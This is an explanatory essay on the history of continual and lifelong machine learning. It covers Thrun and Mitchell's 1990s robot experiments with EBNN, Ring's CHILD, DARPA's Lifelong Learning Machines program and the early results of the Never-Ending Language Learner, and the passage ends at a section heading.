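# What earlier programs to build continually learning machines promised and achieved

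## What is a machine that keeps learning, and how can a program to build one be judged?

Continual learning is the ability of a machine to learn new things over time while keeping what it learned before. People do this without much thought. A new driver improves for years without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. Most AI systems learn during a training period, and their knowledge stays roughly fixed once they are in use. Since the early 1990s, several research programs have tried to change that. Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell worked on robots that would carry knowledge from one task to the next. Mitchell and a large group of colleagues later built the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a system that began reading the web in January 2010. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year program that eventually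 supported 30 research groups.

### Train, freeze, deploy, retrain

A neural network, the kind of program behind most present-day AI, consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Training shows the network examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the right ones. The weights then hold what the network has learned. The developer freezes them, tests the result and deploys it. When users need something the training data left out, the developer trains the network again. DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) says that someone has to take the system out of service and retrain it on extra data for the new situation. Hava Siegelmann, who managed L2M, said there that this approach does not scale. In *Lifelong Machine Learning*, Chen and Liu call it learning in isolation, because each training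 run makes no use of what earlier runs learned.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies lost certification as the main drawback of updating a deployed model. Between release and retirement, a model collects a benchmark report, a review by people who try to break it, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so if the operator changes the weights, they no longer describe the model in use. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add the price of training equipment and the risk of damaging old skills. They write that, in practice, a deployed agent (a program that carries out tasks of many steps) is as capable on its last day as on its first. Their company sells a memory product to address this problem, which gives them a reason to overstate it, but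 their account of frozen weights agrees with DARPA's from nine years earlier.

A system that learns from the work it is doing would break the cycle. An agent that struggled through a difficult customer request on Monday would handle the same request more easily on Tuesday. The lesson need not be stored in the model's weights. Tablan and colleagues have the agent write short rules into an external store after each conversation and look them up later. But the lesson does have to last, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses persistence to distinguish continual learning from temporary improvement. A model can do better on one question by searching for longer, or by trying several answers and choosing among them, yet be unchanged once it has answered.

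Much research on continual learning has never reached this point. Hou and colleagues list three assumptions that classical work shared, mostly without stating them: the system learns in a training stage before deployment, its weights hold what it has learned, and its data come from outside or from an earlier collection. A method can succeed under these assumptions without ever being tried with live users.

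### Continual, lifelong and never-ending

The field's vocabulary dates from the same years as the first robot experiments. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviors "with no final end in mind", with each skill built on earlier ones. In the same year Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, described a robot that faces a collection of tasks over its lifetime and can therefore gather general knowledge that carries over between them. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, gave the intended benefit as less experimentation in the real world. A later definition, which Bing Liu repeats in a 2020 paper on learning on the job, has the same core idea, that a learner that has learned N tasks can use its stored knowledge to help learn task N+1.

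So lifelong learning requires more than retention. Suppose a machine learns ten tasks in a row, keeps all ten, and finds the tenth as slow to learn as the first. It has learned continually in the plain sense, but its earlier learning has not helped it with later tasks, so it would not be the robot Thrun and Mitchell wanted. Researchers use the terms "lifelong learning" and "continual learning" more loosely. Liu writes that they basically mean the same thing and that research under each has stressed different aspects. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), from L2M's evaluators and research teams, observe in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* that the two terms have grown closer in recent years. The distinction is still useful because a program can promise either one, and the two need different measurements.

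Never-ending learning is Mitchell's term and the most demanding of the three. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns many types of knowledge over years, mostly from experience it supplies for itself, uses earlier learning to make later learning possible, and reflects on its own performance enough to avoid plateaus. Formally, a never-ending learning problem is a pair (L, C). L is a set of learning tasks, each of which specifies a function to learn, a measure of performance and a type of experience. C is a set of constraints that tie the solutions together. The paper's example is a mobile robot that learns to choose actions that reach a goal quickly and to predict what any action will do. The constraint requires the chosen actions to be the best ones according to the robot's own predictions, so progress on either task can correct mistakes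 in the other. Over time, all the functions should improve and satisfy the constraints more closely.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* concerns agents that learn from reward by trial and error, and it calls a problem continual only if the best agents never stop learning. If the environment doesn't change, an agent can find a good solution and keep using it without doing worse. To show that continual learning is useful, a researcher therefore has to choose a problem in which an agent that stops learning performs worse.

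### Forgetting, and the balance it forces

Researchers have known about the main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, since the end of the 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that helped draw attention to it. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve the number two. Within five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the ones right.

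People forget too, but less abruptly. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance), and their memory of these pairs faded gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. French attributes the network's collapse to its use of a single set of weights for everything it learns. Sharing weights makes networks useful because it lets them generalize from examples to new cases, but it also means that training on the twos changes the weights that encoded the ones. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

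The usual statement of the problem shows why ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. Tasks arrive in order, and at step $k$ the learner trains on task $k$ with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The aim is to keep the total expected error low over everything so far,

$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_i],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error on task $i$. Plain training on the newest task pushes down only the last term of the sum. The other terms can go anywhere.

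French reports two findings that qualify the arithmetic example. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network needed to relearn the old material, and found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found cases in which it could not. McRae and Hetherington found that when a subject has a lot of internal regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of it no longer suffered catastrophic interference from later lessons. The size of the damage thus depends on the measure and on what the network already knew, and both matter when comparing figures from different programs.

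Freezing the weights after the first lesson would have preserved the ones but left the network unable to learn the twos. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, in which protecting old knowledge and acquiring new knowledge interfere with each other. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes four possible outcomes when a model starts on a new task: it can learn the new task at the expense of the old ones, keep the old ones but fail at the new one, manage both, or manage neither. Long training on changing data can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a separate problem known as loss of plasticity.

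Learning one task can also help with another. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, as when practice with the ones makes the twos quicker to learn. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task. In the arithmetic experiment, practice with the twos had a disastrous effect on performance with the ones. A lifelong learner should show gains in both directions, but Sodhani and colleagues point out that much work on transfer considers only the new task, even when performance on the old ones suffers.

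Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting. The developer mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training, so that a few ones appear among the twos and the sum again includes the old terms. Hou and colleagues describe versions that keep a buffer of real examples, have a model generate imitations of them, or store the network's internal representations. Each version has drawbacks. A buffer of fixed size must cover more and more tasks, while a growing buffer uses ever more memory and training time. A developer who is not allowed to keep the old data, for legal or commercial reasons, has to rely on the imitations.

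### What the L2M evaluators required

Baker and colleagues turned these ideas into three conditions, which they hold to be necessary and together sufficient for lifelong learning:

- **Continuous learning.** The system learns from a changing stream of tasks, some new and some recurring, and keeps consolidating what it learns while it copes with noise and irrelevant material.
- **Transfer and adaptation.** As it goes on, it does better on average at the next task it meets, whether new or familiar, and it holds its performance when the current task changes quickly.
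- **Scalability.** It can go on like this for an arbitrarily long life with limited memory and time.

A system can meet one condition and fail another. A machine that stored a new network for every task, for example, would never forget anything, but it would learn no faster with experience and would eventually fill any memory. In L2M, a team led by the University of Pennsylvania simulated robots wandering through realistic homes and had their system learn to classify household objects one group at a time, with telling chairs from sofas and cushions as one task. One version of the system, META-KFO, scored 2.38 for performance and 3.40 for learning efficiency, where 1 means matching a single-task expert, a system trained on one task only. But it averaged −20.81 on retention, where zero means no forgetting. A second version, DF-CNN, learned less efficiently (1.61) but hardly forgot (−0.44).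 The team chose to develop DF-CNN because it was stable.

META-KFO would have looked like the clear winner if Baker and colleagues had published only the comparison with the single-task expert. Even its success at scalability is qualified, because they used that comparison as a stand-in for scalability and chose not to measure how much computation the systems used. The scores therefore don't show whether either version could run for years on fixed computing resources.

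### Four questions for a program

The same four questions apply to a robot project of 1994, a web reader of 2010 and a military research program of 2017: what the leaders said they would build, when they said they would finish it, what they measured and against which baseline, and what remained in use afterwards.

What counts as failure depends on how a program's promise is worded. Mitchell and colleagues set NELL the goal of running 24 hours a day, forever, and each day extracting more beliefs from the web and learning to read better than the day before. This goal has no deadline, but NELL would fall short of it if its progress plateaued. L2M had a term of four years and a prime objective whose parts can each be measured. In DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), Siegelmann stated that objective as systems that learn continuously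 while they operate, become increasingly expert, stay within safety limits and apply old skills to new situations without forgetting.

Baselines need the closest reading because each tests something different. For NELL, Mitchell and colleagues took the system's state at 12 points between 2010 and 2016, had each version extract beliefs, and checked samples by hand. Comparing a system with its earlier versions can show that it improved, but not whether another method would have read better for the same effort. L2M's single-task expert baseline tests whether one learner can match a set of specialists across the tasks in the experiment. A harder baseline to match is a model trained on all the tasks together, with every example available, and Baker and colleagues cite earlier metrics that use it. This is close to the ordinary retraining that a continual learner would have to replace. A program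 that beat only a forgetful network has shown progress on forgetting, but an operator who can afford to retrain might still have no reason to switch.

Whether a program's results remain in use depends partly on economics. A good method can go unused because retraining got cheaper, and a program that misses its targets can still produce a tool that others adopt. Continued use is some evidence of whether the promise mattered outside the laboratory, but it cannot replace the measurements.

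A program's publicity should be judged separately from its technical goal. The technical goal in DARPA's 2017 announcement was machine learning that applies what it learns in new situations to become better and more reliable, within limits it cannot override. The announcement also quoted Siegelmann calling for "a new computing paradigm" and offered driverless cars that grow safer with experience as an example of what might follow. In 2019 she went further, saying that fixed methods "will quickly give way" to systems that learn in the field, and that L2M's technology would make self-driving cars safer than human-driven ones. A four-year research program could fully meet its technical goal without putting a safer car on the road, so it would be unfair to judge L2M by that promise. It is fairer to judge Siegelmann's forecast about fixed methods, since she was well placed to make it. In July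 2026 Tablan and colleagues were still describing agents whose weights stay fixed at deployment, which counts against the forecast but does not show how well L2M's own systems learned. NELL's builders also made a broader claim, that people will never truly understand machine or human learning until they can build programs that learn as people do. No measure of NELL's accuracy at reading the web could confirm or refute that claim.

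## What did the lifelong robot learning of the 1990s promise, and what did the robots learn?

Most robots of the early 1990s did one narrow job in one kind of place, using a controller that an engineer had written for that job. Thrun saw three obstacles to building a more general robot this way. First, the engineer needs knowledge that is hard to get, and some of it, such as the layout of the user's building, may be unavailable when the robot is designed. Second, turning that knowledge into code takes an enormous amount of programming. Third, even with a complete model, choosing good actions for a general-purpose robot can take an impractical amount of computation.

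A robot that learns can gather the missing knowledge itself, and by 1994 a few machines had learned real skills. One arm learned to insert a peg in a hole without a prior model of either. Pomerleau's system learned from camera images to steer a vehicle at 55 miles per hour on public highways. But most such systems learned a single task in isolation, and harder tasks required more examples, which robots are slow to collect. Thrun identified the time spent experimenting in the real world as what kept learning from succeeding in robotics.

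Thrun and Mitchell proposed that robots reuse what they learn in one task when learning others. A robot has the same body and sensors in every task, and often the same surroundings. What it learns about them while learning to reach a door should still hold when it learns to fetch a cup. Thrun and Mitchell argued that this transfer is essential if robots are to learn in complex settings within a moderate time. Experiments on a few tasks can support the claim that transfer helps, but it is much harder to test whether it is essential.

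Mitchell made an even larger claim in his foreword to Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning* (1996). Given the need for more accurate methods, he found it "difficult to imagine a future for machine learning that does not include this paradigm". He set no date or target, so the measurable part of the promise is the more modest claim that a learner with prior experience needs less new data than one without it.

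### Learning from a value and a slope

Thrun and Mitchell's main tool was explanation-based neural network learning, or EBNN. Each training example contains an input and the correct output, and EBNN adds an estimate of the slope, meaning how much the correct output would change if the input changed slightly.

An example with one variable shows why this is useful. Suppose a robot must learn how many seconds it needs to reach a marker from a distance of $x$ metres, and the true answer is $f(x) = 3x + 2$, or three seconds per metre plus two to stop. It makes one run from 2 metres, which takes 8 seconds. Even if the robot considers only straight lines, infinitely many pass through that point. The lines $f(x) = 8$ and $f(x) = 4x$ both fit, but from 4 metres the first predicts 8 seconds and the second 16. If the robot has already learned from earlier driving that each extra metre adds 3 seconds,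 only one line fits, and it correctly predicts 14 seconds. Even a slightly wrong slope of 2.5 seconds per metre would give a close prediction of 13 seconds.

The gain grows with the number of inputs. The robot in Thrun's main experiment had 46 sensor readings, so each example supplied one target value but 46 slopes, one for each reading.

The slopes come from action models, which are networks that the robot trained earlier. Each model covers one action and uses the current sensor readings to predict what they will be after that action. The models describe the robot and its surroundings and have little to do with any particular goal, so they can serve many tasks.

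The robot now has to learn the function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates how much reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ when its sensors read $s$ and acts well afterwards. In Thrun's experiment the robot got +100 for halting in front of a marker, −100 for losing sight of it, and no reward at other times. Q-learning, a standard method for delayed rewards, works backwards from the end of each attempt and multiplies the value by $\gamma = 0.9$ at each step. If the last action of a successful run is worth 100, the one before it is worth about 90 and the one before that about 81. EBNN processes each attempt in three steps.

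1. It explains the attempt. The action models go over what happened and predict each set of readings from the previous readings and the action taken.
2. It extracts slopes from the explanation. Because the models are neural networks, calculus gives the exact effect of a small change in any of their inputs. For a step before the last, the slope of the target is
$$\nabla_{s_t} Q^{\text{target}} = \gamma \cdot \left[\text{slope of the value at } s_{t+1}\right] \cdot \frac{\partial M(s_t, a_t)}{\partial s},$$
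where $M$ is the action model. This is the chain rule: how far a change in the readings now would alter the next readings, times how far that would alter the value.
3. It trains the network for $Q$ to match the values and the slopes together, by reducing the sum of $E_{\text{value}} + \alpha E_{\text{slope}}$ over all the examples.

The action models are learned from limited data, so their slopes can be wrong. EBNN compares each prediction with what the sensors registered next and gives a slope less weight $\alpha$ when the errors are larger:
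$$\alpha_t = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{\delta_\tau}{\delta_{\max}}\right),$$
where $\delta_\tau$ is the model's error at step $\tau$, $\delta_{\max}$ is a normalizing constant and $T$ is the end of the attempt. If a slope depends on three predictions, each with an error one fifth of the maximum, its weight is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. If even one prediction is very bad, the weight is close to zero, and the robot falls back on ordinary learning from values. Thrun reported that this safeguard was important when the models were weak.

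### What the robots did

Thrun and Mitchell evaluated two approaches on a HERO-2000, a small mobile robot. The tasks included finding its way in unknown indoor environments and a simple find-and-fetch job. These two tasks differed in kind, but they were few for an argument about learning over a robot's whole lifetime. *Exploration and Model Building in Mobile Robot Domains* (1993) describes a related project, in which a robot called COLUMBUS explored and mapped places it had never seen. Its general knowledge was held in two networks, one about how its sensors behave and one about what typical environments look like. COLUMBUS could reuse both networks in the next building, though its task of exploring stayed the same.

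The experiment with the most detailed results used a different robot, Carnegie Mellon's Xavier. Thrun had it learn to drive to a marked target in an ordinary laboratory. Xavier had 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a camera on a movable mount, and every three seconds it chose among seven actions, from sharp turns to driving straight ahead. Thrun ran seven complete learning experiments of 25 to 40 attempts each, some with the action models and some without. When the target stayed in one place, Xavier learned the task in fewer than 19 attempts with the models and fewer than 24 without them. When the target could be anywhere, it needed fewer than 25 with them and fewer than 35 without. Learning always took less than ten minutes of driving.

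The ten minutes leave out the time spent collecting data for the action models, which Thrun trained beforehand, at first on about 800 examples and eventually on 3,000 from some 700 attempts. At three seconds an action, 3,000 examples take two and a half hours of driving. The models saved roughly ten attempts on the harder version of the task, or at most five or six minutes, since no attempt lasted more than eleven actions. At that rate, Xavier would have had to learn about 27 such tasks to save as much time as the data took to collect. This estimate is rough, and harsh in one respect, because nearly all the data were a by-product of other experiments with the robot. But it shows how much the argument depends on a long lifetime with many tasks. Xavier learned only one, and Thrun wrote that he had not yet studied robot control with multiple tasks in practice.

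Stronger evidence for the action models came from situations outside Xavier's training. Thrun moved the marker after training with it in a fixed spot, or blocked the way with large obstacles that the robot had not met while learning the task. Xavier consistently failed to reach the marker without the action models, but succeeded more than 90% of the time with them. This difference is far larger than the saving in attempts, and it best fits the original argument, since knowledge of how the world responds to an action should still apply when the surroundings change. However, the obstacles may not have been new to the models, because Thrun had built up their data over the course of the research and had blocked parts of the laboratory in some experiments.

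Engineers supplied a good deal of Xavier's competence. A ready-made vision routine recognized the marker and kept the camera on it, and another routine slowed or turned the robot whenever it was about to hit something, regardless of the action it had chosen. Thrun also froze the action models before the robot began to learn the task, so learning the task did not improve its general knowledge. Xavier had little chance to forget, because these models were fixed and because it stored every past attempt at the task and learned from all of them again after each new one, an early use of replay.

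### Five objects, then a shoe

Pictures are easier to collect than robot runs, and they allowed a more careful test. In *Learning One More Thing*, Thrun and Mitchell (1994) imagined a robot that fetches various objects and must learn to recognize each from very few images. They took 100 color photographs of each of seven objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drink can, a book, a shoe and a pair of glasses) against white cardboard and shrank them to 10 by 10 pixels. Their learner trained on pictures of the first five objects, then had to tell the shoe from the glasses after one picture of each.

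Examples of hammers don't show what a shoe looks like, but recognizing any object requires ignoring changes in its position, orientation and lighting. Thrun and Mitchell therefore trained an invariance network, which takes two pictures and estimates whether they show the same object. This task is the same for every object, so all five could supply training pairs. When one of the two pictures is a known shoe, the trained network works as a rough shoe detector. Its slopes then indicate which changes to the other picture matter, and EBNN uses them to train a new network for the shoe.

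The invariance network was hard to train. The best early version judged 62.0% of pairs correctly. On pairs showing the shoe and the glasses, it was right only 53.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Thrun and Mitchell got better results by training the network to name the object in each picture at the same time, using extra outputs that they later ignored. It then judged 79.5% of pairs correctly and recognized the shoe 67.0% of the time.

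They then compared EBNN with a plain network trained on the same two pictures, averaging the results over 100 random choices of pictures. The plain network classified 59.7% of the images correctly and EBNN 74.8%. With two pictures of each object, the scores rose to 64.8% and 82.9%. In one run, the shoe and the glasses happened to lie in different parts of their pictures. The plain network learned to tell the objects apart by position and classified 52.5% of the images correctly, while EBNN classified 85.5% correctly.

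Much of what carried over was sensitivity to color. When Thrun and Mitchell removed the color information, EBNN scored 57.9% against 52.4%, and its advantage fell from 15 points to less than six. Removing brightness did not lower EBNN's score. Thrun and Mitchell had chosen objects that differed in color or size, which made color useful to learn about. The method might have done less well with a less carefully chosen collection.

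### Is the n-th thing easier?

Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1996) compared seven methods on the same objects to rule out the possibility that EBNN had succeeded through some peculiarity of its own. Three of the methods learned only from pictures of the shoe and the glasses. The other four also had 100 pictures of each earlier object. One of these learned a new representation of images that placed pictures of the same object close together. Another measured similarity directly with the network that compares pairs of pictures. A third, "learning with hints", trained a single network on all six tasks at once.

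| Method | Uses earlier objects | Accuracy, 2 pictures | Accuracy, 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | no | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Shepard's method (weighted average of neighbors) | no | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Plain neural network | no | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| Shepard's method on learned descriptions | yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Learned similarity | yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| Learning with hints | yes | 62.1% | not available |
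| EBNN | yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

With one picture of each object, three of the four methods that also used pictures of earlier objects scored about 75%, while all the methods without those pictures scored about 60%. The differences within each group were not statistically significant, and Thrun concluded that having earlier data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. But the fourth method, learning with hints, gained hardly anything from the same earlier pictures, so access to past data is not enough without a good way to use it.

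After twenty pictures, most of the advantage was gone. The plain network reached 88.4%, better than two of the methods that had started far ahead of it, and EBNN led by 2.4 points. Thrun expected this, because prior knowledge matters less as new data accumulate. He recommended lifelong learning for fields where collecting data is the main burden, such as service robots and personal software assistants that do various tasks for different users. Where examples are easy to collect, a developer can get most of the same benefit by collecting more of them.

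The title's question can also mean whether learning keeps getting easier as the number of earlier things grows. In Thrun (1995), *Lifelong Learning*, EBNN scored 73.9% on the shoe with two earlier objects, 73.2% with three, 74.2% with four and 74.8% with all five. The learned similarity measure gained more from additional objects, rising from about 65% with two to 75.2% with five, though it did worse with four than with three. The earlier objects thus made the shoe easier to learn, but EBNN got nearly all the benefit from the first two. Five objects are too few to tell whether scores would have risen again with more varied experience.

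Thrun's theory predicted greater gains from experience than his data showed. He treated earlier tasks as evidence about which general properties a new task will have, such as not depending on an object's position. Suppose the learner considers $m$ candidate properties, each true of a fraction $p$ of all the functions it might have to learn, and finds $l$ of them that hold in all $n-1$ earlier tasks. If it assumes that they also hold in the next task, only a fraction $p^l$ of the candidate functions remains. The chance that it has thrown out the correct one is at most
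$$p^{\,n-1} m^{\,l}.$$
With $p = 0.01$, $m = 100$, $l = 3$ and ten earlier tasks, the learner is left with one candidate in a million, and its risk of error is at most $10^{-14}$. With five earlier tasks the bound is $10^{-4}$, and with two it is 100, which guarantees nothing. A few more earlier tasks should therefore make the learner much more reliable. But the calculation assumes that the properties are independent and that the learner can check each one without error, which Thrun himself called "somewhat unrealistic". It also assumes that the tasks are related. If they have nothing in common, he noted, a learner can gain from its past only by chance.

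All these experiments measured forward transfer but did not test retention. Thrun assumed that the data from every earlier task stayed available, and his learner never had to return to the hammer task after learning the shoe task. He wrote that training on tasks one after another would remove the need to keep all the data but would introduce the problem of catastrophic forgetting.

### CHILD, and a book about learning to learn

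Mark Ring worked on a part of the problem that Thrun's experiments had set aside, building one skill on top of another. Ring (1997) presented an agent called CHILD (Continual, Hierarchical, Incremental Learning and Development). He reasoned that an agent must learn in layers if learning at one stage is to support the next. CHILD therefore builds its own network as it learns, using an algorithm called Temporal Transition Hierarchies, and accumulates useful behaviors in environments that give rewards. Xavier's networks, by contrast, kept the size and layout that Thrun had given them.

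CHILD's algorithm can use context from the recent past. Suppose two corridor junctions look identical, but the agent should turn left at one and right at the other. To choose correctly, the agent has to take account of what it passed a few steps earlier. The algorithm could learn to predict sequences in which the next event depends on some fixed number $k$ of earlier ones, but it could not learn arbitrary dependencies over time. Fourteen years after CHILD, which he had subtitled "a first step", Ring published *Recurrent Transition Hierarchies for Continual Learning* (2011), a workshop paper that aimed to remove this limit. Its new method learns as events arrive and discovers new features for itself.

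CHILD also appeared as a chapter of *Learning to Learn* (1998), a book that Thrun edited with Lorien Pratt. In 1997 the two had edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on the transfer of knowledge between tasks. The book brought together several lines of work that had developed separately. Rich Caruana wrote a chapter on multitask learning, in which one network learns several related tasks at once, and Jonathan Baxter wrote one on the theory of learning to learn. The encyclopedia article *Transfer learning* cites both chapters and the special issue, along with Pratt's 1993 work on reusing one network's knowledge in another.

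The ideas lasted, mostly under other names. Multitask learning and transfer learning became separate subjects. Meta-learning, the study of systems that improve their own way of learning, uses a distinction that Thrun drew clearly in 1995. At the base level, a learner picks a function, and each training example is an input with its correct output. At the meta level, it picks a set of functions worth considering, and each training example is the complete data set of an earlier task. His method of judging pairs also resembles later systems that recognize new categories from a few pictures by comparing them in a learned space. None of this requires a machine to keep learning once it is in use, because its developer can collect the earlier tasks in advance and finish training on them all together beforehand.

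Robots that could keep learning over a long life were harder to achieve. Jantz and Doty, who worked toward a robot that could survive indefinitely without human help, had a platform that sustained learning experiments for a week at a time. That is far longer than Xavier's ten minutes, but running for a week does not mean that a robot keeps adding skills. Chen and Liu, in a textbook from well after the robot work, still describe learning in isolation as a tradition that researchers need to make a major effort to break, and they list physical robots among the machines that need something better. Navigation also still needed work. *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (2021) describes classical systems that may keep repeating their mistakes unless they are adjusted on the spot in each new environment, for example by a human expert. Thrun had made much the same complaint about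 hand-built controllers in 1994.

Mitchell's later project, NELL, applied lifelong learning to the web, where a machine can collect new examples all day without having to move.

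## Did the Never-Ending Language Learner read better every day?

The web repeats many facts in different words. Many pages mention that Pittsburgh is a city, for example, so a program that misreads one of them has plenty of other chances. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, built the first version of NELL on the idea that this redundancy would let a machine learn to read from very few examples. NELL was supposed to read better each day as well as add facts. Their test was whether it could go back to yesterday's pages and extract more information from them, more accurately. A growing store of facts would not be enough, because a program can add facts every day without reading any better.

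The team also hoped to build the world's largest structured knowledge base for other AI projects to use. In talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Mitchell went further and called raising a computer to read the web "a path toward disruptive AI progress". These hopes had no date or target, but the promise to read better every day was specific enough to test.

### From a dozen examples to a belief

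NELL started from an ontology, which is a list of the categories and relations it should learn about. The first experiment used 123 categories, such as cities, scientists and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. For each one the team supplied 10 to 15 correct examples and a little extra guidance. They also gave NELL two billion unlabelled sentences from 500 million English web pages. Four components then looked for more examples, each using different evidence:

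- The pattern learner used the words around a name. If known cities often follow "mayor of", other names that follow "mayor of" are probably cities too.
- The list reader searched for web pages with lists or tables that contained several known examples, and took the other entries as new ones.
- The word classifier used the name itself. A name that ends in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- The rule learner looked for regularities among the facts NELL already had. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team also plays in that team's league.

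The components shared one store of facts, the knowledge base. NELL worked in rounds of four steps, and each round took about a day at first.

1. Each component proposed new facts and gave each a probability. The pattern learner and the list reader used the formula $1 - 0.5^{c}$, where $c$ is the number of different patterns that had picked out the fact. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, and four give about 0.94.
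2. A program called the Knowledge Integrator picked out the best-supported proposals. A proposal qualified if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The pattern learner therefore needed four patterns to get a fact accepted on its own.
3. The Integrator threw out proposals that conflicted with what NELL already held, and promoted the rest to "beliefs", the team's word for accepted facts.
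4. The components retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, and the next round began.

The noun phrase "baseball" shows how the third step can catch an error. Suppose the pattern learner has learned that athletes' names often follow "fans of". It then finds "fans of baseball" and proposes baseball as an athlete. NELL already lists baseball as a sport, and its ontology doesn't allow anything to be both a sport and an athlete, so the Integrator rejects the proposal. Baseball also becomes a known non-athlete, and if enough of these turn up after "fans of", the pattern learner drops the phrase as too general. The ontology also requires every athlete to be a person, which is another reason to reject the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues used both constraints as examples in a 2019 tutorial on never-ending learning. Relations have similar checks. "Plays sport" must connect an athlete to a sport,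 so a pair made up of a city and a sport fails.

The method relies on the components making different mistakes. If two of them are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same fact only one time in a hundred. If they tend to be wrong together, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a fact is true.

By 2017, NELL had grown to 293 categories and 461 relations, and it was learning more than 4,100 separate functions, with over a million constraints between them. It had also gained new kinds of evidence, including pictures. A sister program, the Never Ending Image Learner (NEIL), classified a noun phrase using the images that a search engine returned for it. NEIL had its own training procedures and could help only with categories that have a visible form, which excluded musical genres, for example. In *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding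 of Natural Language* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report on a DARPA contract, Mitchell wrote that there was surprisingly little research on never-ending learning systems, and he named only NELL and NEIL.

### The first 67 days

Carlson and colleagues let the first version run for 67 days. It finished 66 rounds and accepted 242,453 beliefs. About 95% of them put a name in a category (BMX bicycling is a sport), and the rest connected two names (Will Smith starred in *Seven Pounds*). People did little except approve or reject the rules that the rule learner proposed, which took a few minutes per batch. For example, they rejected a rule that would have labeled every blog in the media business a New York newspaper.

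Several judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of beliefs that are true. The last column below is the estimated precision multiplied by the number of new beliefs.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Estimated precision | New false beliefs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

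These estimates average 74% when weighted by the number of beliefs. With samples of 100, each estimate has a margin of error of up to about ten points, far too little to explain the fall from 90% to 57%. NELL kept accepting beliefs at nearly the same rate while their accuracy dropped, so the last third of the run added almost four times as many false beliefs as the first third.

Some categories held up better than others. In smaller samples of 25, record labels were 100% correct in all three periods, while accuracy for cities fell from 92% to 80% and then rose to 96%. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of new beliefs in that category rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Spam from gambling sites had filled it with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Card games may have supplied about one in thirteen of the false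 beliefs from the last period.

Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easy facts early, so it had to read better and better just to maintain the same precision. It also made mistakes from which it learned to make more mistakes, which researchers call semantic drift. Their example starts from the true belief that cookies are a baked good. The pattern learner found sentences in which cookies "are enabled in" something, and treated the phrase as a sign of baked goods. It then proposed that "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, were a baked good. The word classifier had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it supported the proposal, and NELL accepted it. Both components had made the mistake because of the same word. The first version of NELL also never withdrew a belief, so persistent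 cookies stayed among the examples from which it learned about baked goods.

The later facts were harder, so NELL may not have been reading worse, but the falling figures show that it was not improving fast enough to keep up.

The team had intended to guide NELL for 10 to 15 minutes a day. In June 2010 they began a more thorough review, according to the project's own overview, as quoted by History of Information. Every few weeks they spent about five minutes on each category and relation, labelling the most blatant errors where NELL was going wrong. For the 178 categories and relations of the first experiment, one review would take about 15 hours. From then on, NELL trained on these labels as well as its own. A spot test in July found an average precision of about 87% over all categories and relations. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 74%, because an average over categories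 can give card games the same weight as any other category, however many false card games NELL had collected. But the result is consistent with regular correction having helped. By October, Mitchell (2010) reported about 440,000 beliefs in an ontology that had grown to roughly 500 categories and relations.

### Rereading the same text

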